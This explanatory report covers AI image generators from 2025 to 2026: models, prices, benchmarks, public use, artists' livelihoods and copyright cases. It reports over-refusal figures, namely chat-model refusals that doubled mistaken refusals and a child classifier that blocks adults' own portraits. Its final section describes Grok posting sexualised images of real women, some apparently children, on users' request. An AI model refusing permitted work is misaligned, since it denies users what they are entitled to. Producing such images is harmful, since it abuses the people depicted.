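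| Released | Model | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | Pictures from the chat model itself |
| August 2025 | Nano Banana | Consistent characters, combined pictures |
| November 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | Reasoning, facts from outside sources |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | More speed, smaller and denser text |
| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | A cheaper model that accepts up to 14 pictures |
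| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | Reasoning, web search |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 | Closer likeness to reference photographs |
| October 2026 | Nano Banana 2.1 | More precise edits at half the price |
| November 2026 | GPT Image 2.6 | More speed, animated GIFs |

A reasoning image model works through the request in text before making the picture. For a poster of this week's weather, it can look up the forecast, decide what belongs in each panel and draw the panels. Google released a model that does this before OpenAI did: Nano Banana Pro, which VePrompts' *Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) API Pricing* dates to 20 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 can also check its own pictures and make several related ones from a single request, though the extra work takes time.

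Image models have become much better at editing. In September 2026 Willison gave the more precise version of GPT Image 2.5 a line chart of spending on coding agents at OpenAI and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it thoughtfully. The result kept the chart's title, labelled axes and steep final climb, and added a raccoon in a lab coat in the foreground. Google's current model is Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reports that Google switched its picture editor to this model in mid-November and that the model is less likely to make changes nobody requested.

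Image generation has also become faster. GPT-4o often took up to a minute per picture. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the faster of its two current models can make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds.

### Billions of pictures, for a few cents each

More than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025). By November 2026 the company was reporting 4 billion a week, nearly 300 times the rate it gave for DALL·E 2 in September 2022. The newer figure includes images made through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it overstates the growth within ChatGPT.

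In November 2026, 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI executive quoted in IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). ChatGPT users don't need a separate account or program to make a picture.

Developers pay by the token. When the API launched, Willison, in *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API*, quoted OpenAI's estimates of about $0.01, $0.04 and $0.17 for the output of a square image at low, medium and high quality, and called the model quite expensive. A high-quality square image took 4,160 output tokens, which at $40 per million comes to just under 17 cents. OpenAI's announcement gave slightly higher figures, up to $0.19.

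TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026) lists $30 per million output tokens for both of OpenAI's current models. At that rate, an image that uses about 4,170 tokens would cost 12.5 cents, but the token count depends on the picture's size and a new complexity setting. Google's prices are easier to compare. The first Nano Banana cost 3.9 cents an image. Blanco (2026), in *Nano Banana 2.1 de Google*, gives 6.7 cents for Nano Banana 2 and 3.36 cents for its successor, both for pictures about 1,000 pixels wide.

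### The owner's rules

Unlike Stable Diffusion's users, people who use these assistants can't fine-tune the model on their own drawings, examine it or switch off its filters. They also have to send the company any photograph they want the assistant to work with.

At the 2025 launch, OpenAI checked each request at several points. The chat model could refuse to start a picture. If it went ahead, classifiers examined the prompt and any uploaded images, and further models examined the finished picture before the user received it. OpenAI tested these checks on thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the rules:

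| Checks in use | Produced a forbidden picture | Refused an acceptable request |
|---|---|---|
| On prompts and finished pictures | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |

In deliberately difficult conversations, refusals by the chat model stopped about a third of the forbidden pictures that the other checks had missed, but more than doubled the number of mistaken refusals. On prompts closer to real use, the full set of checks refused fewer than 1% of acceptable requests, though it let through forbidden pictures in 6.8% of cases.

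OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic photographs of children, and it deliberately tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In tests, the classifier recognised 97% of the photographs of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as such were something else. A young-looking adult could therefore be unable to edit their own portrait.

Companies can also loosen their rules. OpenAI had tried to prevent DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It argued that this would help satire and education, and it left public figures to find out about the opt-out themselves. Developers could choose a less restrictive filter than the standard one. Other companies set different limits. xAI's Grok, for example, later produced sexualised pictures of real people.

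Central control offers some protection to people in the pictures. OpenAI closes abusers' accounts, attaches metadata that identifies each picture as coming from OpenAI, and has built an internal search tool to help check whether an image came from its model. Someone running an open model at home can avoid these measures.

Owners can also withdraw a model that people rely on. Google released Nano Banana 2.1 on 6 October 2026 and, according to Blanco, could shut down Nano Banana 2 from 29 October. Developers who had built products on the older model had about three weeks to test the new one and switch to it.

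## How the progress is measured, and what the famous milestones show

People often illustrate the progress of image generators with a row of sample pictures in date order, each more lifelike than the last. Ian Goodfellow posted the best-known row on 15 January 2019. Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces its caption, "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation", and its links to five papers from 2014 to 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on security risks, had already printed faces from the first four of those papers. In December 2022, Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* extended the row to nine pictures, and the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* reprinted it the same month.

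### Nine pictures from 2014 to 2022

These are the systems behind the nine pictures:

| Year | System | Method | Task | Largest width in pixels | What its developers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The first GAN | GAN | Random faces | 48 | Code |
| 2015 | DCGAN | GAN | Random faces | 64 | Code |
| 2016 | Coupled GAN | Two linked GANs | Random faces | 128 | Code |
| 2017 | Progressive GAN | GAN | Random faces | 1,024 | Code and weights |
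| 2018 | StyleGAN | GAN | Random faces | 1,024 | Code and weights |
| 2019 | StyleGAN2 | GAN | Random faces | 1,024 | Code and weights |
| 2020 | DDPM | Diffusion | Random faces | 256 | Code and weights |
| 2021 | DALL·E | Transformer over image tokens | Any caption | 256 | Only the autoencoder |
| 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | Any caption | 1,024 | Nothing |

The first six pictures are good evidence of progress on one narrow task. They show the same subject and come from the same family of methods, and the later GANs' scores on a single set of faces also improved. But faces were an unusually easy subject for GANs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that researchers often study a task widely because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks means less than it seems to.

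That report also called the newest pictures "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", and Our World in Data makes a similar claim about the 2017 picture. Progressive GAN's developers, who made that picture, were more modest. The Decoder says the faces they generated could fool people who didn't look closely, which is probably nearer the truth.

After 2019 the row of pictures is harder to interpret. DDPM's pictures were smaller than StyleGAN2's and not clearly better. In 2021 the task changed from generating a random face to generating a picture of anything a user can describe. The last picture shows a Pomeranian on a throne between two tiger soldiers. It has no human face, so we can't tell from it whether faces had improved since 2019. DALL·E also trained on 128 times as many GPUs as StyleGAN, so part of the difference comes from spending more on hardware.

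Each picture is also a single selected example. OpenAI used CLIP to choose most of DALL·E's published samples, and Nvidia used truncation to generate StyleGAN's, so a typical result from either system looked worse.

The row also doesn't show what people could make in each year. Nobody outside OpenAI could use DALL·E in 2021, and Google kept Imagen to itself in 2022. Our World in Data noted that the latest systems often refused to generate human faces, to prevent abuse. But by then anyone with a gaming computer could generate faces with Stable Diffusion, which doesn't appear in the row.

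### Where FID misleads

A score calculated from thousands of pictures avoids the problem of selection. Researchers have mostly used FID, which compares the features that the Inception network finds in real and generated pictures. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) checked FID against human judgement. They generated pictures with 41 models, trained on four datasets, and paid more than 1,000 people to judge, one picture at a time, whether each was real or fake. From the 207,000 answers they calculated the human error rate, which would be about 50% if people couldn't tell the generated pictures from photographs at all.

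Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets and roughly tied with GANs on the fourth, FFHQ faces. But FID often ranked the GANs higher. Stein's team found that the diffusion models' worse FID scores were not due to a lack of variety in their images.

A large part of the cause was Inception, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When the team mapped which parts of a picture influenced the score, the important regions in a portrait usually lay outside the face. In a bedroom, they covered a single object. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a newer network trained without category labels, made the ranking agree with people's answers. FID comparisons between GANs and diffusion models, including several earlier in this history, therefore probably overrate GANs, at least for subjects other than faces.

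Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, found a starker contradiction at Google. They used Muse, a model that fills in image tokens over several rounds, and made a worse version by stopping it early. Both versions drew the same 1,633 prompts from the same random numbers, so the pictures differed mainly in quality. Three raters judged each pair:

| | Full model | Stopped early |
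|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |

FID preferred the version that people rejected. In another test, the team corrupted pictures with gradually stronger distortions, and the FID at first improved.

FID's assumption that the features follow a bell curve can also hide large differences. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real pictures, but is always −1 or 1, half the time each, in generated pictures. Both distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, so the FID is zero even though they are very different. In practice, Inception's features do form separate clusters, because its training pushes pictures of different categories apart.

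FID also depends on the number of pictures. It uses 2,048 features, so the program has to estimate about 2.1 million different variances and covariances for each set of pictures. With few pictures those estimates are poor, and the error differs between models, which can change the models' ranking.

Jayasumana's team proposed replacing both parts of the calculation. Their score, CMMD, takes its features from CLIP instead of Inception and compares the two sets directly:

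distance = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two real pictures, y and y′ are two generated ones, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as their features move apart. The distance rises if the generated pictures resemble each other more than they resemble the real ones. CMMD does not assume that the features follow a bell curve. It ranked the two versions of Muse correctly, but that is a single comparison within one model. Like FID, CMMD ignores the prompt.

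### A bet about a fox in lipstick

Early text-to-image models were poor at compositional prompts, which specify several objects and how they relate. In June 2022, soon after DALL·E 2 appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would master such prompts by June 2025. Critics thought the failures showed that the models didn't understand language, while Alexander expected larger models to fix them.

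They agreed on five prompts. One was for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth, and another was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The others involved a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. The model had ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it produced at least one correct image for at least three of them.

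Three months later Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. The model couldn't be used to generate people, so the prompts had robots instead. Readers objected to the substitution and doubted that every detail was correct. Vitor didn't concede, and Alexander withdrew the claim. In 2025 the generator in GPT-4o satisfied all five prompts, and Vitor agreed that the bet was over.

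Alexander was right about the date, but the bet is weaker evidence about what caused the improvement, because GPT-4o differed from DALL·E 2 in design and training as well as size. One success in ten attempts was also a low bar, and the 2022 dispute shows how much the result depended on who judged the pictures.

### Automatic tests of prompts

GenEval, introduced in 2023, applies fixed rules instead, which *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Its 553 short prompts specify one or two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, or a position such as "left of". An object detector looks for the objects in each picture and draws a box around each one it finds. CLIP then identifies the colours, and a program compares the positions of the boxes. In 2023, GenEval's verdicts matched human judgement for 83% of pictures.

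GenEval became less accurate as the models improved. Its detector was trained on COCO photographs, in which a dining table usually appears from above with chairs or people around it. When a newer model drew a table by itself, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the image wrong. An image of a suitcase under a table can also fail because the bounding boxes around the two objects overlap.

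Kamath's team collected 23,226 human judgements on eight models to measure the error. Some of the results, as the percentage of pictures that match their prompts:

| Model | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 75.4 | 93.1 |

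Qwen-Image scored six points higher than Nano Banana on GenEval, but people rated Nano Banana slightly higher. Research papers often report gains of two or three points on this test, far less than its error of up to 17.7 points. When another program first added detail to the prompts, Nano Banana's human score rose to 96.7, leaving almost no room for a higher score.

*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GenEval rejected 227 of that system's pictures, and the language model GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can make mistakes too, but the result agrees with the human study.

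Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). One ten-element prompt asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". When people checked the images, the best model had got every element right for only 35.8% of the prompts. Small errors add up, so a model that gets each element right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Counting, spatial relations and actions between animals were the hardest.

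### Rankings from blind votes

Several websites avoid automatic judges by asking visitors to vote. A visitor sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without the names of the models, and chooses the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of votes for it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

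OpenAI's models led these rankings for much of 2026. According to Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026), GPT Image 2 opened a lead of more than 240 points on Arena in April, the largest in the site's history. By the rating formula, a lead of 240 points means voters would choose its picture over the runner-up's about 80% of the time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that Microsoft's model was second there in August. In November, EconoTimes' *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image Rankings* (2026) reported that OpenAI models ranked ahead of the best Chinese model on a third site.

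Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists these leaders from soon after the release of GPT Image 2.5 in September:

| Model | Rating | Expected share of votes for the leader against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1195 | – |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 1189 | 51% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1171 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1153 | 56% |

The ratings have a margin of error of at least about nine points, so the first two models are tied. Even the fourth-ranked model would win 44 votes out of 100 against the first.

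Ratings are meaningful only within their own list. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page rated GPT Image 2 at 1339, 168 points higher than the later version did. The site may have rescaled its ratings. On Arena, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 had 1296 points in late November but ranked only eleventh, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The same report stresses that the votes measure taste, not ability. For example, a voter who likes the light in a picture may not check whether it has the right number of flamingos.

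### Can people tell?

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known test of whether people can recognise generated faces. They used 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 photographs of real people with similar ages, sexes and ethnic backgrounds. The 315 participants each judged 128 faces and were right 48.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A second group of 219 people, who learned what flaws to look for and heard after each answer whether it was correct, were right 59% of the time. A third group of 223 rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a scale from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48.

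Nightingale and Farid had left out pictures with obvious flaws or busy backgrounds. Their result therefore applies to StyleGAN2's better faces, the ones someone would choose for a fake profile. Stein's participants judged unselected pictures, so the error rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not" covered many more subjects and generators. More than 12,500 people gave about 287,000 answers, and the company reported in 2025 that 62% were correct. People did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. The higher score doesn't mean that people had become better at telling real pictures from generated ones since 2022, because the pictures were different.

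*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) describes a test in which 13 production professionals chose the pictures they preferred for Everypixel, a company that sells image generation. GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but had no statistically clear advantage when the two were compared directly. The group was too small to settle much, and the test measured which pictures people preferred, not whether they believed them.

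Detection rates from quizzes are probably too optimistic for pictures that people scroll past, because everyone who took the quizzes knew that some pictures were fake. In March 2023 Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, used Midjourney to picture Pope Francis in a long white puffer coat and posted the results online. One picture spread across social media within a day or two, and many people took it for a photograph, including the model Chrissy Teigen, who wrote that she had believed it without a second thought. A careful viewer could have recognised the fake, because the fingers didn't close properly around the cup in the Pope's hand. But the scene was harmless and only mildly surprising, and few people examine a funny picture for errors.

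### What current models still get wrong

In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for prompts that the newest models fail. Each of their 801 prompts contains a condition that a program can check. One asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Twenty-three sixes make 138, so the model has to lower some of the dice by exactly seven in total. Another asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

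To grade a picture, a vision model first marks the evidence, for instance by drawing a box around each die, and an ordinary program then counts the marks. On questions of this kind, the verdicts matched human answers 91.5% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the vision model answered directly.

The best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met all the conditions for 23.9% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 managed 14.9%. The last column gives the results for GPT Image 2.5 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts first:

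| Ability | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 2.5 | GPT Image 2.5, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate text | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Working out an unstated answer | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and molecules | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 |
| Consistency across a picture | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 |
| Large numbers and exact measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
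| Physical laws | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Facts about the world | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 |

Rewriting the prompts more than doubled the overall score, to 33.0%. Many of the failures were therefore in planning, which a language model can do in advance by choosing the value of every die. Rewriting didn't help with perspective, because the image model still has to draw the geometry even when the description is correct.

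GPT-6 Astra, a language model, did better than any image model by writing a program that drew the picture. It met all the conditions for 40.5% of the prompts. A program can place exactly 23 dice, but GPT-6 Astra's pictures scored lower for aesthetics, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51 for GPT Image 2.5.

Open models failed almost completely. FLUX.2 [dev] scored 3.5% and Qwen-Image 2.2%, although people had judged Qwen-Image nearly equal to Nano Banana on GenEval's simple prompts. The test's scores broadly match the rankings from blind votes, with exceptions such as Nano Banana Pro, which is only in the middle of those rankings.

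Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so a score of 24% doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary requests fail. Wu and colleagues report similar weaknesses from their own tests. Models that produce convincing photographs still fail to reassemble a picture from jumbled pieces, a task that requires moving each piece without redrawing it.

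## Who makes images now, and the effects on artists and on people depicted

About a quarter of American adults were making or editing pictures or videos with chatbots by early 2026. Estimates from other surveys range from 9% to 32%, largely because they cover different periods and tools.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 9% had made an image with AI in the past week, up from 5% a year earlier. The share who had made a video stayed at about 3%. The Institute suggests that free access through products such as Google's Gemini may explain the rise in image-making. The survey also began about ten weeks after ChatGPT's new image generator appeared. The respondents came from online panels, which exclude people without internet access.

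In a survey by the UK's science ministry, DSIT (2026), 32% of adults had used AI to create or edit images, videos or music in the previous three months. The ministry wrote to randomly chosen addresses and received 30,698 usable answers between November 2025 and March 2026. A second question in the survey points to a lower figure. Generative AI users made up 59% of adults, and 40% of them listed images, video or sound among their uses, which is about 24% of all adults. The figures may differ because some people remember their phone's photo editor only when a question describes it. *AI Adoption in the UK*, from the trade body BIMA, gives a figure of 15% of UK internet users for the past month.

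Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society* reports Pew's overall figure of 24%.

| Survey | What people had made or edited with AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, six countries | Images | Past week | 9% |
| BIMA, UK internet users | Images or videos | Past month | 15% |
| DSIT, UK adults | Images, videos or music | Past three months | 32% |
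| Pew, US adults | Images or videos, using a chatbot | Ever | 24% |

Age makes a large difference and sex almost none. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives 24% for men and 23% for women. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), and dividing the second column by the first gives the third:

| Age | Use chatbots | Make or edit images or videos with them | Share of chatbot users who do so |
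|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 34% | 52% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 18% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 5% | 22% |

Older people are less likely to use a chatbot, and those who do are less likely to make pictures with it. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) found a similar age gap in AI use generally in the UK, where 79% of people aged 16 to 24 used AI tools, compared with 54% of all adults.

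OpenAI's own study sampled messages instead of asking people to recall their use. It drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) reports that multimedia, which includes making and analysing images, grew from 2% to over 7% of usage after the 2025 image release. These are shares of messages, so someone who revises a picture 20 times counts far more than someone who makes one.

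The study also used first names as a rough guide to sex. Newswav's *OpenAI study finally reveals how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that users with typically masculine names used ChatGPT more often for multimedia. This doesn't contradict Pew's finding, since equal numbers of men and women may make pictures even if the men send more requests.

None of these surveys covers India, which Google named in September 2025 as the country that used Nano Banana most. Figures from Europe and the US can't be assumed to hold worldwide.

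### What still limits access

Many people who don't use these tools don't want to. In Pew's full report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that six in ten Americans who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use them. In the UK, DSIT found that 44% of non-users preferred to do things without AI, and 32% felt they didn't know enough about it.

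Money still affects access, even though the main services have free versions. In Pew's survey, 41% of adults with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 66% of those with upper incomes. Income is linked to education, age and type of work, so price doesn't explain the whole gap. But free users can make only a limited number of pictures, and a good graphics card costs more than many subscriptions do over several years. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people had no internet access in 2025.

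Language is probably a smaller obstacle than it was with the first Stable Diffusion, because chat assistants can process requests in many languages before generating an image. Image generators still render text poorly in some scripts, and a request in Swahili for a picture of a kitchen can produce an American one.

Access also depends on where a person lives. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Russia, and the licence of the Chinese model H3-Image excludes four large markets. Even people with access may have requests blocked by content rules, and they usually have nobody to appeal to if a service wrongly refuses a medical illustration or a political cartoon.

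### Artists who adopted the tools

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied people who already made pictures. Using more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site, they compared artists who adopted text-to-image tools with artists who hadn't, before and after adoption. Over time, adopters published about 25% more work, and each view of their work was about 50% more likely to result in a favourite.

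Zhou and Lee measured novelty by comparing each work with earlier ones on the site. Adopters' most original subjects became more original, but their average subject became less original. In visual style, both their average and their most original work became more conventional. Artists who explored new ideas with the tools gained the most favourites, whether or not their earlier work had been unusual.

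The comparison controls for lasting differences between artists, but adopters chose when to start. A burst of enthusiasm might lead an artist both to post more pictures and to take up AI, which would make the tools seem to raise output more than they do. The study is decent evidence that the tools let willing artists produce more work that other users liked, but it gives no evidence about their incomes, because it counts favourites rather than sales.

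### Artists who sold pictures

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam examined a large online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated pictures in December 2022. They compared markets on the site that AI pictures had entered with markets they hadn't. The number of images for sale rose by 78% a month, and buyers bought more pictures. The number of active sellers who didn't use AI fell, and AI pictures replaced some of their sales. Buyers gained from the larger choice, partly at the expense of existing sellers.

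Two studies found that freelance image work declined relative to less affected work after image generators appeared. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied more than a million job advertisements on a freelancing site from July 2021 to July 2023. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image creation fell by 17% relative to work that AI could not easily do. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied individual freelancers on Upwork. After DALL·E 2 and Midjourney arrived, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 3.7% fewer jobs a month and earned 9.4% less than those in less affected fields. Together, these figures imply that the average job paid about 6% less.

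Both studies compare one kind of work with another, so anything else that affected designers more in those months could distort the result. Demand for online freelancers was also settling after the pandemic. Some clients may have moved to other sites, and neither study tracks freelancers who found better work elsewhere. However, the data mostly predate image generation inside ChatGPT, which is much better at the lettering and revisions that commercial clients want, so the later effect could well be larger.

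Illustrators' own accounts are consistent with the sales data. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of the illustrators who responded, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their work. Only 787 members of all professions replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to respond.

Most of the billions of new pictures do not replace work that an artist would have been paid for, so their number cannot simply be weighed against these losses. Someone who turns a family photograph into a cartoon, for example, would rarely have hired an illustrator. Many such users each gain a little, while the losses fall on a much smaller group, for whom a 9% drop in earnings is serious. The studies provide stronger evidence for the direction of both effects than for their size. None of them measures whether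 beginners can still get the routine commissions through which many illustrators learned the trade.

### The dispute over training images

Artists and photo agencies object that developers copied their pictures without permission or payment to build products that compete with them. This is worse for some artists because users can request imitations of their work by name. Developers reply that a model learns general patterns, as a student does in a museum, and that copyright has never protected a style. They also argue that nobody could negotiate licences for billions of pictures.

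Licensing billions of pictures may be impossible, but a usable generator doesn't necessarily need that many. Adobe and Getty Images both launched generators in 2023 that they had trained largely on pictures they had rights to, and both paid contributors. It is less clear whether a generator trained on fewer pictures would match the best models.

Much of the legal argument depends on whether a model contains copies of its training pictures. Stable Diffusion's original file has about two bytes for each English-captioned picture in LAION-5B, so it can't contain them all, but it can contain some. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data. Among the resulting 175 million images, they found near-identical copies of 109 training pictures. Copying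 was therefore very rare, even among the pictures most likely to be copied.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the use of millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its main claim because it couldn't show that anyone had trained the model in the UK. It then argued that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025, ruling that the weights do not store the photographs.

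Getty did win a narrow point about trade marks, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with its watermarks. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, notes that Stability AI can't shift that liability to its users. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even a win there wouldn't settle whether training inside the UK needs permission, because Getty gave up that claim. A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court took a different view of language models, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce.

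**Andersen v Stability AI.** The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California in January 2023, and later added Runway. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims continue, including the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains protected works. At that stage he had to decide only whether the claims were plausible. The court scheduled the trial for April 2027.

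Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. In their complaint, they put film stills beside Midjourney's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Their case is easier to explain to a jury than Andersen's because anyone can recognise the characters in the output. The studios asked for up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Midjourney answered that training is fair use and pointed out that many of its subscribers had Disney or Universal email addresses. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September.

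Fair use is the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied the rule to language models trained on books in June 2025. Both ruled for the developers on training, but they disagreed about the effect on the market. William Alsup compared the complaint that models would produce competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria thought a flood of competing works could often make training unlawful, though the authors suing in his case had not produced evidence of that harm.

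For image generators, the marketplace studies are the kind of evidence Chhabria had in mind. They would help artists only if a court accepts that competition from new pictures that aren't copies counts as harm to the originals. They also can't separate the harm caused by using copyrighted pictures without a license from the harm a fully licensed generator would have caused anyway.

New plaintiffs continue to sue. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that the photography company Evox Productions accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car pictures.

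### Who owns a generated picture

In the United States, a person who only types a prompt does not own a copyright in the picture. The law protects work by human authors, and in January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control over how the model expresses an idea. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, and the user doesn't determine the details of any of them.

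Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule by naming his machine as the sole author of a picture. The courts ruled against him, and Mills reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Because Thaler claimed no creative part for himself, the case didn't decide how much human work is enough. Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture won the prize in Colorado, raised that question. He had used 624 prompts, but the Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the generated parts from his claim. He sued in 2024.

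People can copyright what they add to generated images. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its individual Midjourney pictures. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image its maker built by repeatedly selecting and replacing regions, with protection covering the selection and arrangement of the parts.

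A service's terms may say that the user owns the output, but a company can only transfer rights that exist. A business that uses an unedited generated picture as its logo may therefore be unable to stop others copying it under copyright law, though trade mark law could still help. The same rule applies to pictures made on hosted services and on home computers. It also means that human illustrators can still offer clients an exclusive right to a picture, which a prompt can't provide.

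### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often directly under the original picture, so the woman, her colleagues and strangers could all see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million pictures Grok had posted, so the estimate for children rests on roughly 100 pictures. The group did not look at the prompts, so it couldn't tell how many pictures started from a real person's photograph or lacked that person's consent.

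On 9 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics said turned abuse into a premium feature. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. About a week after the first restriction, xAI said it would stop Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Journalists could still get such images from Grok's separate app.

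The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has tracked AI-generated versions of it since 2023. That autumn it found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. In 2024 the charity confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 51 the year before. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024.

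These counts don't form a single trend, because the first covers images, the second reports and the third videos. They also depend on where analysts look, and analysts may mistake the most realistic fakes for photographs. But changes in how analysts search can't alone explain such a large increase in videos.

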